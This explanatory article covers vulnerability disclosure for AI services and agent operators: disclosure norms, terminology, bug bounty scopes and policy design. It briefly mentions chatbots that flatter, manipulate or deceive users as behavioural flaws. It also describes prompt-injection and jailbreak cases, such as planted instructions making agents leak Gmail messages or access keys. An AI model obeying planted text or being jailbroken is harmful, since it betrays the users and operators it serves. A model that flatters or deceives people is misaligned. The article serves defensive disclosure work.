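# Vulnerability disclosure and security contacts for AI services and agent operators

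## How vulnerability disclosure works, and who takes part in it for an AI agent

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness in a product or service, usually first to the party who can repair it and later to the people it put at risk. Outsiders find many of these weaknesses but cannot repair systems that belong to someone else, so much depends on whom they tell and how that party responds. Software companies and security researchers have developed customs for disclosure over decades. Businesses that run AI services have adopted these customs, but some parts suit AI services poorly.

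In early 2026 Jason Kao, founder of the security firm Fog Security, tested Amazon Quick, a business-analysis service with AI chat agents run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Companies that use the service can turn off the chat agents for their staff. Kao turned them off for a whole account, signed in as an ordinary user and sent a question directly to the server, bypassing the web page. The agent answered. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) reports that AWS had enforced the block only in the web page, not on the server.

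Kao reported the flaw to AWS on 4 March through HackerOne, a platform that receives vulnerability reports for companies. AWS had fixed the service in every region by 12 March. It rated the severity as "none" and did not issue a public notice or write to customers. When the story came out in May, Kao argued that AWS should have told customers, because some had relied on a control that did not work. AWS replied that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to do anything.

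### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordination

Kao told the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product, about the vulnerability before telling the public. He could also have kept quiet, or published it the day he found it. Locksmiths were already arguing in the nineteenth century about whether their trade should keep the weaknesses of its locks to itself.

The argument for keeping a vulnerability secret is that attackers may never find it if nobody mentions it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, says in *Disclosure Choices* that vendors also stay silent to protect trade secrets and avoid bad press. It is hard to know how often secrecy works, because its successes and most of its failures stay hidden. Its weakness is that someone else, possibly a criminal, can find the same vulnerability independently.

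Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability at once, often with working attack code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. Supporters want potential victims to know as much as their attackers do. They also think vendors fix flaws faster when customers are angry. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, condemned the practice in 2001 as "information anarchy". Opponents argue that most users can't act on the details until the vendor has a fix ready, while low-skilled attackers get a method they couldn't have devised alone. Supporters reply that attackers may already have the method, and that users who lack the skill to act on the details can hire someone to do it.

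The approach Culp's side favoured was first called responsible disclosure, and Microsoft later asked people to call it coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The reporter tells the responsible party privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. It became the norm, I think, because it gives each side what it cared about most. Users get a fix before attackers get the details, and a deadline stops the vendor from stalling indefinitely. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, made 90 days a common deadline. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates cases between reporters and vendors. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows it to publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to reach an unresponsive vendor, whether or not a patch exists.

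Reporters are not obliged to coordinate with the vendor. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to US federal agencies, states that anyone who holds information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time without notice. A vendor can only make coordination more attractive than publishing immediately. CERT/CC observes that most vendors and researchers have settled on giving the vendor some time before publication, though after nearly three decades of handling cases it still saw no single right answer.

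A reasonable time for a vendor to fix a vulnerability depends on how long it is likely to stay unknown to others, and AI tools are shortening that period. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut the time it allows other vendors from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs.

### From finding to publication

Two international standards, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, cover the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and disclose vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 30111, last updated in 2019 (ISO/IEC, 2019), covers how they investigate and fix vulnerabilities between those two steps. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* is a free handbook for people who run the process, and it draws on the centre's own cases.

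The order below combines CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* with CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA wrote its guide with the US National Security Agency and its Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

1. Finding. Someone comes across the weakness. CISA and its partners want testers to go no further than they must to confirm it; a question about mangoes is a good example.
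2. Report. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, describes the weakness to the vendor. A reporter who cannot reach the vendor can go to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the parties.
3. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report, within two or three business days if it follows the agencies' suggestion. They advise against using the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook a report or leak it.
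4. Triage. The vendor checks that the report is right, judges how much harm could follow and decides how urgently to act. The "none" that AWS gave Kao's finding was a triage decision, and Fog Security disputed it.
5. Fix. The vendor changes the code or, failing that, offers a workaround such as a different configuration. Ideally it lets the reporter test the repair and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in its products.
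6. Advisory. The vendor writes a public notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions, the severity, any known attacks and the remedy. The notice normally carries a CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability.
7. Publication. The vendor, the reporter and any coordinator release what they know at a time they have agreed.

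AWS took Kao's report as far as the fix and stopped. It wrote no advisory, and the public account came from the reporter's side.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

Kao found a missing security check, which any security engineer would recognise. AI systems also fail without an attacker, and people from different professions describe those failures in different words. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms, which the Amazon Quick case can illustrate.

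| Term | Definition | In Amazon Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy, explicit or implicit, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | The server answers users whom an administrator has barred |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | The same gap, as a way for things to go wrong even if nobody means harm |
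| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's word for threats to software | The same gap, as something that a determined employee could exploit |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | An employee whose company has banned the agents uses one anyway |

Hazard and vulnerability are near-synonyms from two professions, with almost identical definitions. In practice, the difference is that a vulnerability involves an adversary. CISA and its partners define it as a weakness that someone can exploit. If a chat agent recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a person who asked an honest question, that behaviour is a flaw and a hazard, but few security teams would call it a vulnerability. If the person takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. Flaw is the broadest term and covers every row of the table.

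The choice of word matters to a reporter because companies differ in which of these problems they accept reports about, and AI developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds. Longpre and colleagues built a form that instead sorts reports with plain questions, such as whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

### The parties to an AI agent

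Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness. The model generates text that describes what to do next. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns this text into actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a request over the internet. The harness also holds the permissions, so it determines what the agent can access.

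A furniture shop might put an agent on its website to answer questions and rebook deliveries. The shop is the operator because it runs the agent and offers it to others, but it probably built very little of it. One company supplies the model, another the framework that serves as the harness, and a third the MCP server that connects the agent to the delivery calendar. (An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.) These three companies are developers. The shopper is a client, and so is any software agent that shops on a person's behalf. A reporter is an outsider who finds a flaw and tells someone about it. If the reporter cannot work out which company to tell, a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA may pass on the report.

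Many of the vulnerabilities that affect AI agents are in software that operators buy or download. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and that half of those from 2026 were in frameworks for building and running agents. Only a handful of the 2,076 have led to confirmed attacks. In November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens more in software built around the Model Context Protocol. The five that the firm had made public had fixes, but many of those it had reported privately did not yet. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Because Anthropic wrote the protocol and other companies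 wrote much of the software that uses it, someone who finds a vulnerability could plausibly report it to several organizations.

Vulnerability reports about AI systems often involve prompt injections or jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system acts on the text as if it were an instruction. The text can come from almost any source. For the assistant in Amazon Quick, AWS lists web search results, files that users upload and the output of remote MCP servers among the places where outside content can enter. A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to ignore its own content rules, whereas the user in a prompt injection is often the victim and has done nothing unusual.

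Researchers at the security firm Check Point demonstrated a prompt injection against ChatGPT's agent in 2026. Agents working for different accounts could reach the same internal service, and the researchers used it to pass hidden instructions to another account's agent, which then handed over email from that user's connected Gmail. The researchers told OpenAI, which confirmed that it had withdrawn the component, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI both developed and operated the agent, so the researchers had one obvious party to tell.

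### When the product is a running service

When customers install the software themselves, publication helps them find out that there is a patch to apply. CERT/CC's *Deployment* says that "CVD isn't over until the fix is deployed". Customers stay exposed until somebody applies the patch, and people don't apply patches they haven't heard of.

When a service runs on the vendor's own machines, the vendor both writes and deploys the fix. CERT/CC's *Other Roles and Variations* explains that the last vulnerable system can then be safe within minutes of the code change. Clients benefit from that speed, but they can't see what happened, because nobody outside the vendor can install the patch or compare the old code with the new. Kao could check the fix to Quick because he knew which request to send, and Quick refused the same request after the fix. Administrators who had never heard of the vulnerability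 had no reason to try it. Help Net Security advised administrators with audit duties to ask AWS how the vulnerability had affected them, but this helps only those who read about it.

Google's researchers noted that cloud providers often don't request a CVE identifier when they fix flaws found by AI tools, so the published counts also leave out an unknown number of repairs.

Most agents mix the two arrangements. The furniture shop runs its agent as a service, but if it installed the framework itself, it has to apply the framework developer's patches like any other customer. In CERT/CC's terms, the shop is then both a vendor to its shoppers and a deployer of other companies' code. When the framework's developer publishes an advisory, attackers can read it on the same day as the shop. Google's researchers saw one group exploit a newly published vulnerability in a remote-access product within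 four days. Shoppers cannot see whether the shop has installed the fix.

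## Which AI failures a disclosure policy should cover

The scope of a disclosure policy is the systems and types of failure a vendor accepts reports about. Jason Kao's finding in Amazon Quick was easy to classify as a security flaw because AWS had left out an ordinary permission check. If Kao had instead coaxed the agent into writing abusive text, or noticed that it gave women worse career advice than men, many vendors would have replied that this was not a security matter. Some would have given him nowhere else to report it.

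Researchers and vendors disagree about whether AI failures need new disclosure policies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, surveyed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and described two positions. One is that AI failures are special and do need new policies. The other is that vendors must act on a leak whatever its cause. For example, if a stranger can read a customer's address, it doesn't matter under this view whether a faulty database query exposed it or a prompt made a language model reveal it.

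### The case for treating AI failures as special

The case has four premises: AI systems are probabilistic, their failures are hard to reproduce, nobody can fully patch them, and many of the harms are unrelated to security.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which makes reported attacks hard to check. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review from late 2024, the staff who check incoming reports said that when an attack fails for them, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter was wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. Repeating the attack resolves most of this uncertainty. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a script can run them. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, and security teams accept reports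 of them.

A failure is harder to reproduce if the system changes before the vendor checks the report. Google's staff noted that closely related models respond differently, and that a problem can vanish and return as the company retunes a model. Users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using. The vendor therefore needs to know the time, the model and the surrounding conversation, and should ask for these details rather than refuse the report.

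The premise about patching is the best supported of the four. Google's staff thought that a model might have infinitely many possible jailbreaks. OpenAI, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, argued that problems with model security are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Piao and colleagues remark that some vendors seem to be shipping products that they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. Developers can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but neither is certain to work. An operator can often limit the damage without touching the model, for example by removing the agent's access to the address book. Clients who rely on the system also have more need to hear about a weakness if nobody can repair it.

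Unlike the others, the premise about harm affects what a vendor should accept. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), discrimination and dangerous advice can all occur without an attacker. Piao and colleagues give the opposing argument that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, so what is new about AI is mostly that people expect more of it. That seems right but incomplete. Higher expectations are reasonable where an agent, unlike a spell-checker, makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview.

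So the first three premises affect what a report should contain and what the vendor can promise in return, and only the premise about harm affects scope. Google's figures are consistent with this. In the first year it received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led the product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as in its other reward programmes. But Google had excluded jailbreaks from the start, so the figures leave out some of the reports that would have been hardest to handle.

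### Two earlier proposals

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *Securing AI* (2022) that disclosure had to adapt to machine learning. It named four differences from ordinary software:

- Patches often close only part of the hole, and they cost money or performance.
- Many systems are therefore inherently vulnerable, much like old computers whose maker no longer supports them.
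- Systems adapt to their users, so one customer's copy may have a weakness that another's lacks.
- Demonstration attacks are brittle, and serve better as warnings than as weapons.

CSET concluded that reporters should describe ways to limit the damage as well as patches, and should inform users as well as vendors.

The points about patching still hold. The point about individual users needs adjusting because huge numbers of people now share the same hosted models, though their agents still differ in the tools and data they can reach. The claim about brittle attacks is out of date. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to make coding agents from all three companies reveal access keys and other secrets.

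Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a separate disclosure process for AI flaws alongside the ordinary one for vulnerabilities. The organisation that manages CVE identifiers defines a vulnerability by its damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a biased model may damage none of them. They also noted that users expect machine-learning systems to make mistakes. A vendor learns almost nothing from a report that its spam filter missed one email, but a report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is useful.

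They defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The vendor would state these in a model card, a standard document that describes a model's purpose and limitations. If the vendor promises in the card that images of professionals will match the demographic proportions of the US workforce, a skewed set of images is a reportable flaw. This definition is narrower than the one in *FLARE-AI*, which also counts violations of unwritten policies.

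Because the vendor writes the card, a vendor that promises little has few promises to break. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse one. They offer two remedies. A purpose that the card leaves out would come into scope once enough people used the model for it. And a reporter whose report the vendor rejects could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data. The panel matters most for claims of bias, where the vendor often holds the only data that could settle the question. Vendors have been reluctant to give up the authority to decide which reports are valid. Anthropic's current bounty rules, for instance, give Anthropic sole discretion to decide whether a vulnerability exists.

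### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They found some kind of reporting document for 168 of the companies, but only 48 of those documents mentioned AI failures. They extracted all 422 passages about AI from these 48 documents. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and one coded the rest. They then recorded each type of AI failure that a policy named and whether the vendor accepted it, which gave 140 entries. The most telling entries are below.

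| Type of failure | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation (users doing what they have no permission to do) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model, for instance by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
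| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and cover only the minority of vendors that had written anything about AI. Vendors may also fix AI failures that their policies don't mention. Cursor, a coding tool, fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code, though its policy has nothing on AI failures.

The rows also overlap. If a prompt injection makes an agent reveal a customer's file, a vendor can classify the failure by its result, as unauthorised access to data, or by its method, as prompt injection. Vendors accepted unauthorised access every time they named it, and accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 cases. Piao and colleagues read this as support for the view that a leak counts as a leak whatever method caused it. This is fair evidence for that view, but the entries come from different vendors, and some vendors that excluded prompt injection may still pay for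 a leak.

The researchers also collected vendors' reasons for exclusions. Eight vendors said that reporters could not show enough impact, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned reproducibility, four thought the risk was low, and only two said that they could not patch the problem. So the technical arguments for treating AI as special account for a minority of the reasons. "Expected behaviour" seems the weakest reason, because clients may not have expected the behaviour even if the vendor did.

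Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overcounts incidents that attract press attention and misses security holes that vendors fixed quietly. Even if the true share is half as large, these problems would still make up about a fifth of incidents. Piao and colleagues recommend a dedicated way to report them, rather than adding them to bounty programmes, so that vendors can at least track the trends. Eight vendors in the sample, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, already had a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI issues.

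### Changes since August 2025

The study's record of policy changes stops in August 2025, and three of the largest vendors have rewritten their rules since.

Google made the smallest change. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a single reward programme for AI, with up to $20,000 for the most serious findings. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what is in scope, including attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data without the user's approval or steal a model's parameters. Jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections that affect only content are out of scope. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly excluded harmful answers that people could already find online. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct complaints about content to the feedback function inside each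 product, because it records the model version and the user's context. That helps with the reproduction problem, although it is less clear what reply people who complain will get.

OpenAI went further in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), which opened a second programme, alongside its security bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It pays when an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided that the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts other harmful actions by agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum security reward to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), but did not change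 the scope.

In May 2026 Anthropic replaced an unpaid disclosure policy with a public bounty, but its exclusions for model behavior changed little. The older policy, which Anthropic keeps in its published history, excluded adversarial testing of models and problems with their responses. The new one excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Both give the same email address for reporting such problems.

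The largest vendors now accept more reports about harm caused by agents but still exclude most reports about content from their public bounties. Critics doubt that outsiders can tell how fairly vendors apply these rules. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can check whether OpenAI is defining safety issues narrowly to save money, because the company does not reveal which safety reports it has accepted or why.

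### Transluce's two categories

Transluce is a nonprofit that tests other organisations' AI systems, so it needs rules for reporting flaws rather than receiving reports. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, sorts findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific and feasible technical fix exists. Transluce usually tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer. Most other problems with a model, such as flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health, count as behavioural flaws. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer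 before publishing, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. For example, publishing the fact that a chatbot flatters its users would help criminals little and would let customers choose a different chatbot.

The condition about a fix is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities, but Google's staff doubted that anyone could fully prevent jailbreaks. These positions are compatible if a fix means blocking the particular technique in the report, which a developer often can do. A stricter reading would move some of the most dangerous findings into the category where the developer may get no warning. An operator who borrows these definitions should drop that condition and keep the other two.

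### Four hard cases

Suppose a shopper talks the furniture shop's agent from the previous section into writing obscene limericks about sofas, and nobody else sees them. The limericks break the shop's rules, so this is a flaw, but it hardly damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Google's staff left such jailbreaks out partly because they affect only the user's own session. That is sensible for a chatbot that only talks, but it works badly for an agent that can act. If the shopper uses the same trick to get a refund that the shop doesn't owe, the shop loses money even though everything happens in the shopper's own session. Kao didn't leave his own session either. A better test is whether the user got something they had no right to.

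A universal jailbreak is more serious. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines it as a general technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules whatever the question, whereas a narrow jailbreak depends on one question or context. Because it is reliable by definition, the complaints about reproduction mostly don't apply. It could also harm people outside the conversation, since someone could use the answers to make a weapon. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for one that extracts detailed answers to a set of dangerous biological questions, and OpenAI raised its reward for a similar find from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. Both programmes are closed to the general public, and Anthropic's participants need its consent to publish even the jailbreaks it has resolved. The furniture shop can't retrain the model, but it should still accept the report and pass it on, because the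 reporter may not know whose model the shop uses.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a delivery note, and the agent responds by emailing another customer's address to the attacker. This is a vulnerability under every definition here and under the new rules at Google and OpenAI. It is less settled how reliable the attack must be. Under OpenAI's 50% threshold, an attack that works one time in ten earns no reward. Yet an attacker who tries it on 20 customers has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88) and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. The threshold is a defensible way to decide which reports to pay for, because it saves staff time, but the shop shouldn't use it to decide which reports to read. It could ask reporters how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked.

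Finally, the shop uses an agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and the agent marks down people over fifty. This is a flaw under the broad definition in *FLARE-AI*, but not a vulnerability, because there is no attacker and no leak. For Cattell and colleagues, whether it is a flaw would depend on the promises in the model card, and Transluce would most naturally treat it as behavioural. An applicant would find it hard to prove, because each applicant sees only one rejection while the shop holds all the rankings. Cattell and colleagues warn that even a fair hiring model may not match the population exactly, so a panel might reasonably dismiss a small gap. But if the shop demanded a working demonstration, as Anthropic's bounty does for software vulnerabilities, it would shut out the people the agent had harmed. The shop should accept one applicant's account and do the statistics itself.

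### A scope rule for an operator

These cases suggest that an operator should define its policy's scope by what happened, not by the technique that caused it. The policy should name a channel (an address or form) for reporting each type of failure, even if the operator pays for reports of only some types. The furniture shop's version could look like this.

| What the reporter saw | Where to send it | Bounty |
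|---|---|---|
| Someone got data, money or an action that they had no right to, by any method | Security contact | Yes, if the shop pays bounties |
| One technique defeats the model's rules on almost any question | Security contact, who also tells the model's developer | Optional |
| The agent treats a group unfairly, gives dangerous advice or spreads a damaging falsehood | Safety address, read by someone with the power to change or stop the agent | No |
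| One bad answer, or a jailbreak that affects nothing beyond the user's own screen | Feedback button in the chat | No |

The main objection is the volume of reports. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme until the end of the year, because of a surge in automated submissions that were mostly invalid. It left its other programmes open. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* adds that the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, had ended their bounty in January. Payment attracts some of these submissions, which is a reason to keep the paid rows narrow. Unpaid channels will get junk too, and the shop can reasonably close a report that doesn't describe anything that happened.

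A small operator can run three channels without three teams. Both addresses can reach the same person, as long as that person knows which reports to hand to whoever runs hiring. Reporters will sometimes pick the wrong channel. OpenAI's staff move misdirected reports between its two programmes, and a small operator should also move them instead of closing them.

The wording of exclusions also matters. Tripadvisor told researchers that attacks on its AI systems were ineligible, and Piao and colleagues class the company among the vendors that refuse AI reports altogether. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, but the next paragraph of its rules gives an address for reporting them. The shop can do the same with little effort by following every "not eligible for payment" with where to send the report.

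## What a disclosure policy should contain

Besides setting out which reports the operator wants, a disclosure policy has to persuade people to send them. When CISA ordered US federal agencies to publish disclosure policies in 2020, it described what can go wrong when people find a vulnerability. Some can't find out where to report it. Some get no answer, assume that nobody is fixing the problem, and publish it to force a fix. Others keep quiet because they fear legal action.

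The guide that CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners published in July 2026 is the fullest official list of what to put in a policy. It is a set of best practices with no legal force (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The agencies wrote it for software makers and online services of every kind and gave no rules for AI agents, so an agent operator has to work those out for itself.

### What AI vendors offer now

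Many AI vendors don't publish an address for vulnerability reports. Piao and colleagues looked for a reporting channel at 264 vendors, checking each vendor's site, the main bounty platforms and a directory of security.txt files. They found none at 96 vendors (36%). Some of those 96 published a general statement about security, but 27% of the whole sample had neither a channel nor a statement. Another 21 vendors gave an address and little else. About 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 40% paid bounties.

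Model developers did best, with only 8% lacking a disclosure channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science platforms. The sample left out firms that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the furniture shop. Firms that small probably do worse.

A vendor can have a disclosure channel but a policy that covers little. Nearly 40% of the vendors had fewer than six of the fifteen elements that the researchers looked for, and 6% had all fifteen. The table shows the elements that best match the agencies' list.

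| Element | In the 120 policies that do not mention AI | In the 48 that do |
|---|---|---|
| A way to send a report | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions for writing the report | 76% | 79% |
| Systems in scope | 49% | 88% |
| Prohibited actions | 51% | 60% |
| Rules on publishing | 50% | 56% |
| Limits on who may take part | 28% | 38% |
| Response commitments | 31% | 65% |
| Safe harbor | 18% | 67% |

Safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and keep to the policy, shows the widest gap. About 54 vendors offered it (0.18 × 120 + 0.67 × 48 ≈ 54), or one in five of the whole sample. Even among vendors that wrote about AI reports, a third offered no safe harbor. Companies with mature programmes write longer policies, which tend both to mention AI and to promise more, so the gap doesn't show that thinking about AI makes a company kinder to researchers. The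 first column also includes the 21 bare addresses, but leaving them out would raise 18% only to about 22%.

### Who may test, and what

The agencies want a disclosure policy to be open to anyone, whatever their age or nationality, except where sanctions law forbids contact. With a narrower policy, an operator may turn away the only person who has found a vulnerability. With an agent, that person is often a customer. For example, a hair salon's booking agent might give a customer a stranger's phone number when she asks about Thursday. If she has never heard of vulnerability disclosure, she will think a page addressed to "security researchers" isn't meant for her.

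Testers may also use their own AI agents. Two vendors in the Edinburgh study have rules on this, including that testers must tell the vendor when AI helped write a report. An operator should decide who is responsible if a tester's agent does damage. The simplest choice is whoever set the agent to work.

The agencies advise making the scope as wide as possible. Criminals will ignore a list of permitted servers, so a narrow list mainly keeps honest people from finding the weaknesses. Under the 2020 order, US federal agencies could start with a single system, but they had to add at least one more every 90 days and cover everything within two years. A small firm that is nervous about a wide scope could expand gradually in the same way.

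The scope of testing is harder to define for an agent than for a server, because an agent acts through other companies' tools. The operator of a booking agent can authorize testing of the agent's instructions, memory, permissions and calendar integration code, but has no right to authorize attacks on the payment company the agent uses. A workable rule is that testers may try to make the agent misuse any of its tools, but may not attack the companies that provide them.

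### Rules of testing that suit an agent

The agencies' examples of prohibited acts include planting malware, copying or deleting data, changing the system, accessing it repeatedly, overloading it and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These bans keep a test from causing the damage it is meant to prevent. Several of them would also forbid ordinary testing if applied literally to an agent.

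A cautious reader could take a ban on social engineering to cover prompt injections and jailbreaks, because both work by deceiving the agent. The operator should say that testers must not deceive staff or customers but may deceive the agent. A ban on making changes is also a problem, because an agent with a memory changes a little with every conversation. So is a ban on repeated access, since a tester may need about 300 tries to catch an attack that only works some of the time. A daily message limit protects the service and the operator's model bill while still allowing the test. Some vendors have written much vaguer rules. Piao and colleagues quote one against "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which doesn't tell testers what is allowed.

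A disclosure policy should include a rule for testers who plant text for an agent to read. To show that a booking agent obeys instructions hidden in customer reviews, a tester has to put an instruction where the agent will read it. If the agent reads the same reviews for every customer, even a harmless test instruction will reach other customers, and it may still be there weeks later. Testers should plant text only where it will reach their own test accounts and no one else's, and should tell the operator where they put it.

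An agent may repeat one customer's details to another, so a tester can see other people's data without trying to. By the time the tester notices, the details are on the screen and in the chat history. The policy should tell testers to stop and not ask for a second record to confirm the problem. CISA's 2020 order requires federal agencies' disclosure policies to forbid passing personal information on to third parties. An agent operator's policy should also forbid pasting the conversation into another AI service to get help with the report.

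Outsiders are limited in what they can safely prove about an agent that can spend money. Agoragentic, a small online marketplace for AI agents, prohibits testers from starting or simulating unauthorised payments and asks them to check before running any test that could affect money. That is prudent, but it means a tester can't demonstrate a suspected flaw such as an agent refunding anyone who asks.

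Test accounts remove much of the risk that testing will harm real customers. If the operator offers a fictional business with invented customers and dummy payments, testers can plant text, steal data and demand refunds without hurting anyone. The operator probably needs this setup for its own testing anyway. The setup has to run the same software as the real service, or testers will report problems that real customers don't have and miss some that they do.

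Test accounts don't help with material that is illegal to possess. A tester who gets an image-generating agent to produce a sexual image of a child may commit a crime in many countries, whatever the motive, and no operator can authorise it. The joint guide doesn't cover this. A policy should tell people not to attempt it. If such material appears unprompted, they should not save it or attach it to a report. They should give the operator the time and the conversation number, and contact the police or a national hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

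### The report and its route

The agencies suggest setting a minimum for a report, such as a summary of the vulnerability or a demonstration, and separately describing what an ideal report contains. The minimum reduces follow-up questions, but setting it too high would exclude reporters like the salon customer with the stranger's phone number.

For an agent, the time and conversation number are usually enough if the operator keeps logs, because it can look up the rest there. The exact words and the number of attempts also help. Some of the vendors most open to AI reports also want researchers to suggest a fix. A small operator should welcome suggestions but not require them.

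The agencies recommend considering anonymous reports, and CISA's order obliges federal agencies to accept them. If an anonymous reporter includes the conversation number, the operator can use the agent's logs to find their account, so the operator has to promise not to look it up.

CISA advised federal agencies to make reporting a vulnerability easier than tweeting about it. It recommended a web form but also expected agencies to handle reports that arrive by email, through the press office or on social media. Operators of AI agents have a further reason to keep security mail apart from customer support, because an agent may be answering the support mail. Reports about prompt injection often quote the injected text, so a support agent that reads one is exposed to the attack. Either a person or a program that can only sort mail should read the security inbox.

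### What the operator promises in return

The agencies' period of two to three business days for acknowledging a report addresses silence, the second reason CISA gives for people giving up. Piao and colleagues note that earlier research with bug hunters repeatedly found frustration with slow replies, disputes over severity and little feedback. Vendors' promises in their sample ranged from a reply within 90 days to one "as soon as possible", which sets no deadline.

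An operator can promise to acknowledge a report, which takes a minute, and give only a target date for the fix. Promising a fix by a certain date is risky because AI tools can produce reports faster than people can read them. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects by July 2026, and that some volunteer maintainers asked the company to slow down. The agencies also allow a national coordinator, such as CISA, to replace or supplement a firm's own programme. A firm with no security staff should at least consider using one.

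The policy should also specify who will learn of the vulnerability before publication. The agencies warn that a secret is more likely to leak, even by accident, when more parties share it. An agent's operator may have to tell the model's developer and the makers of the agent's tools, so a reporter should know this in advance when deciding whether to be named.

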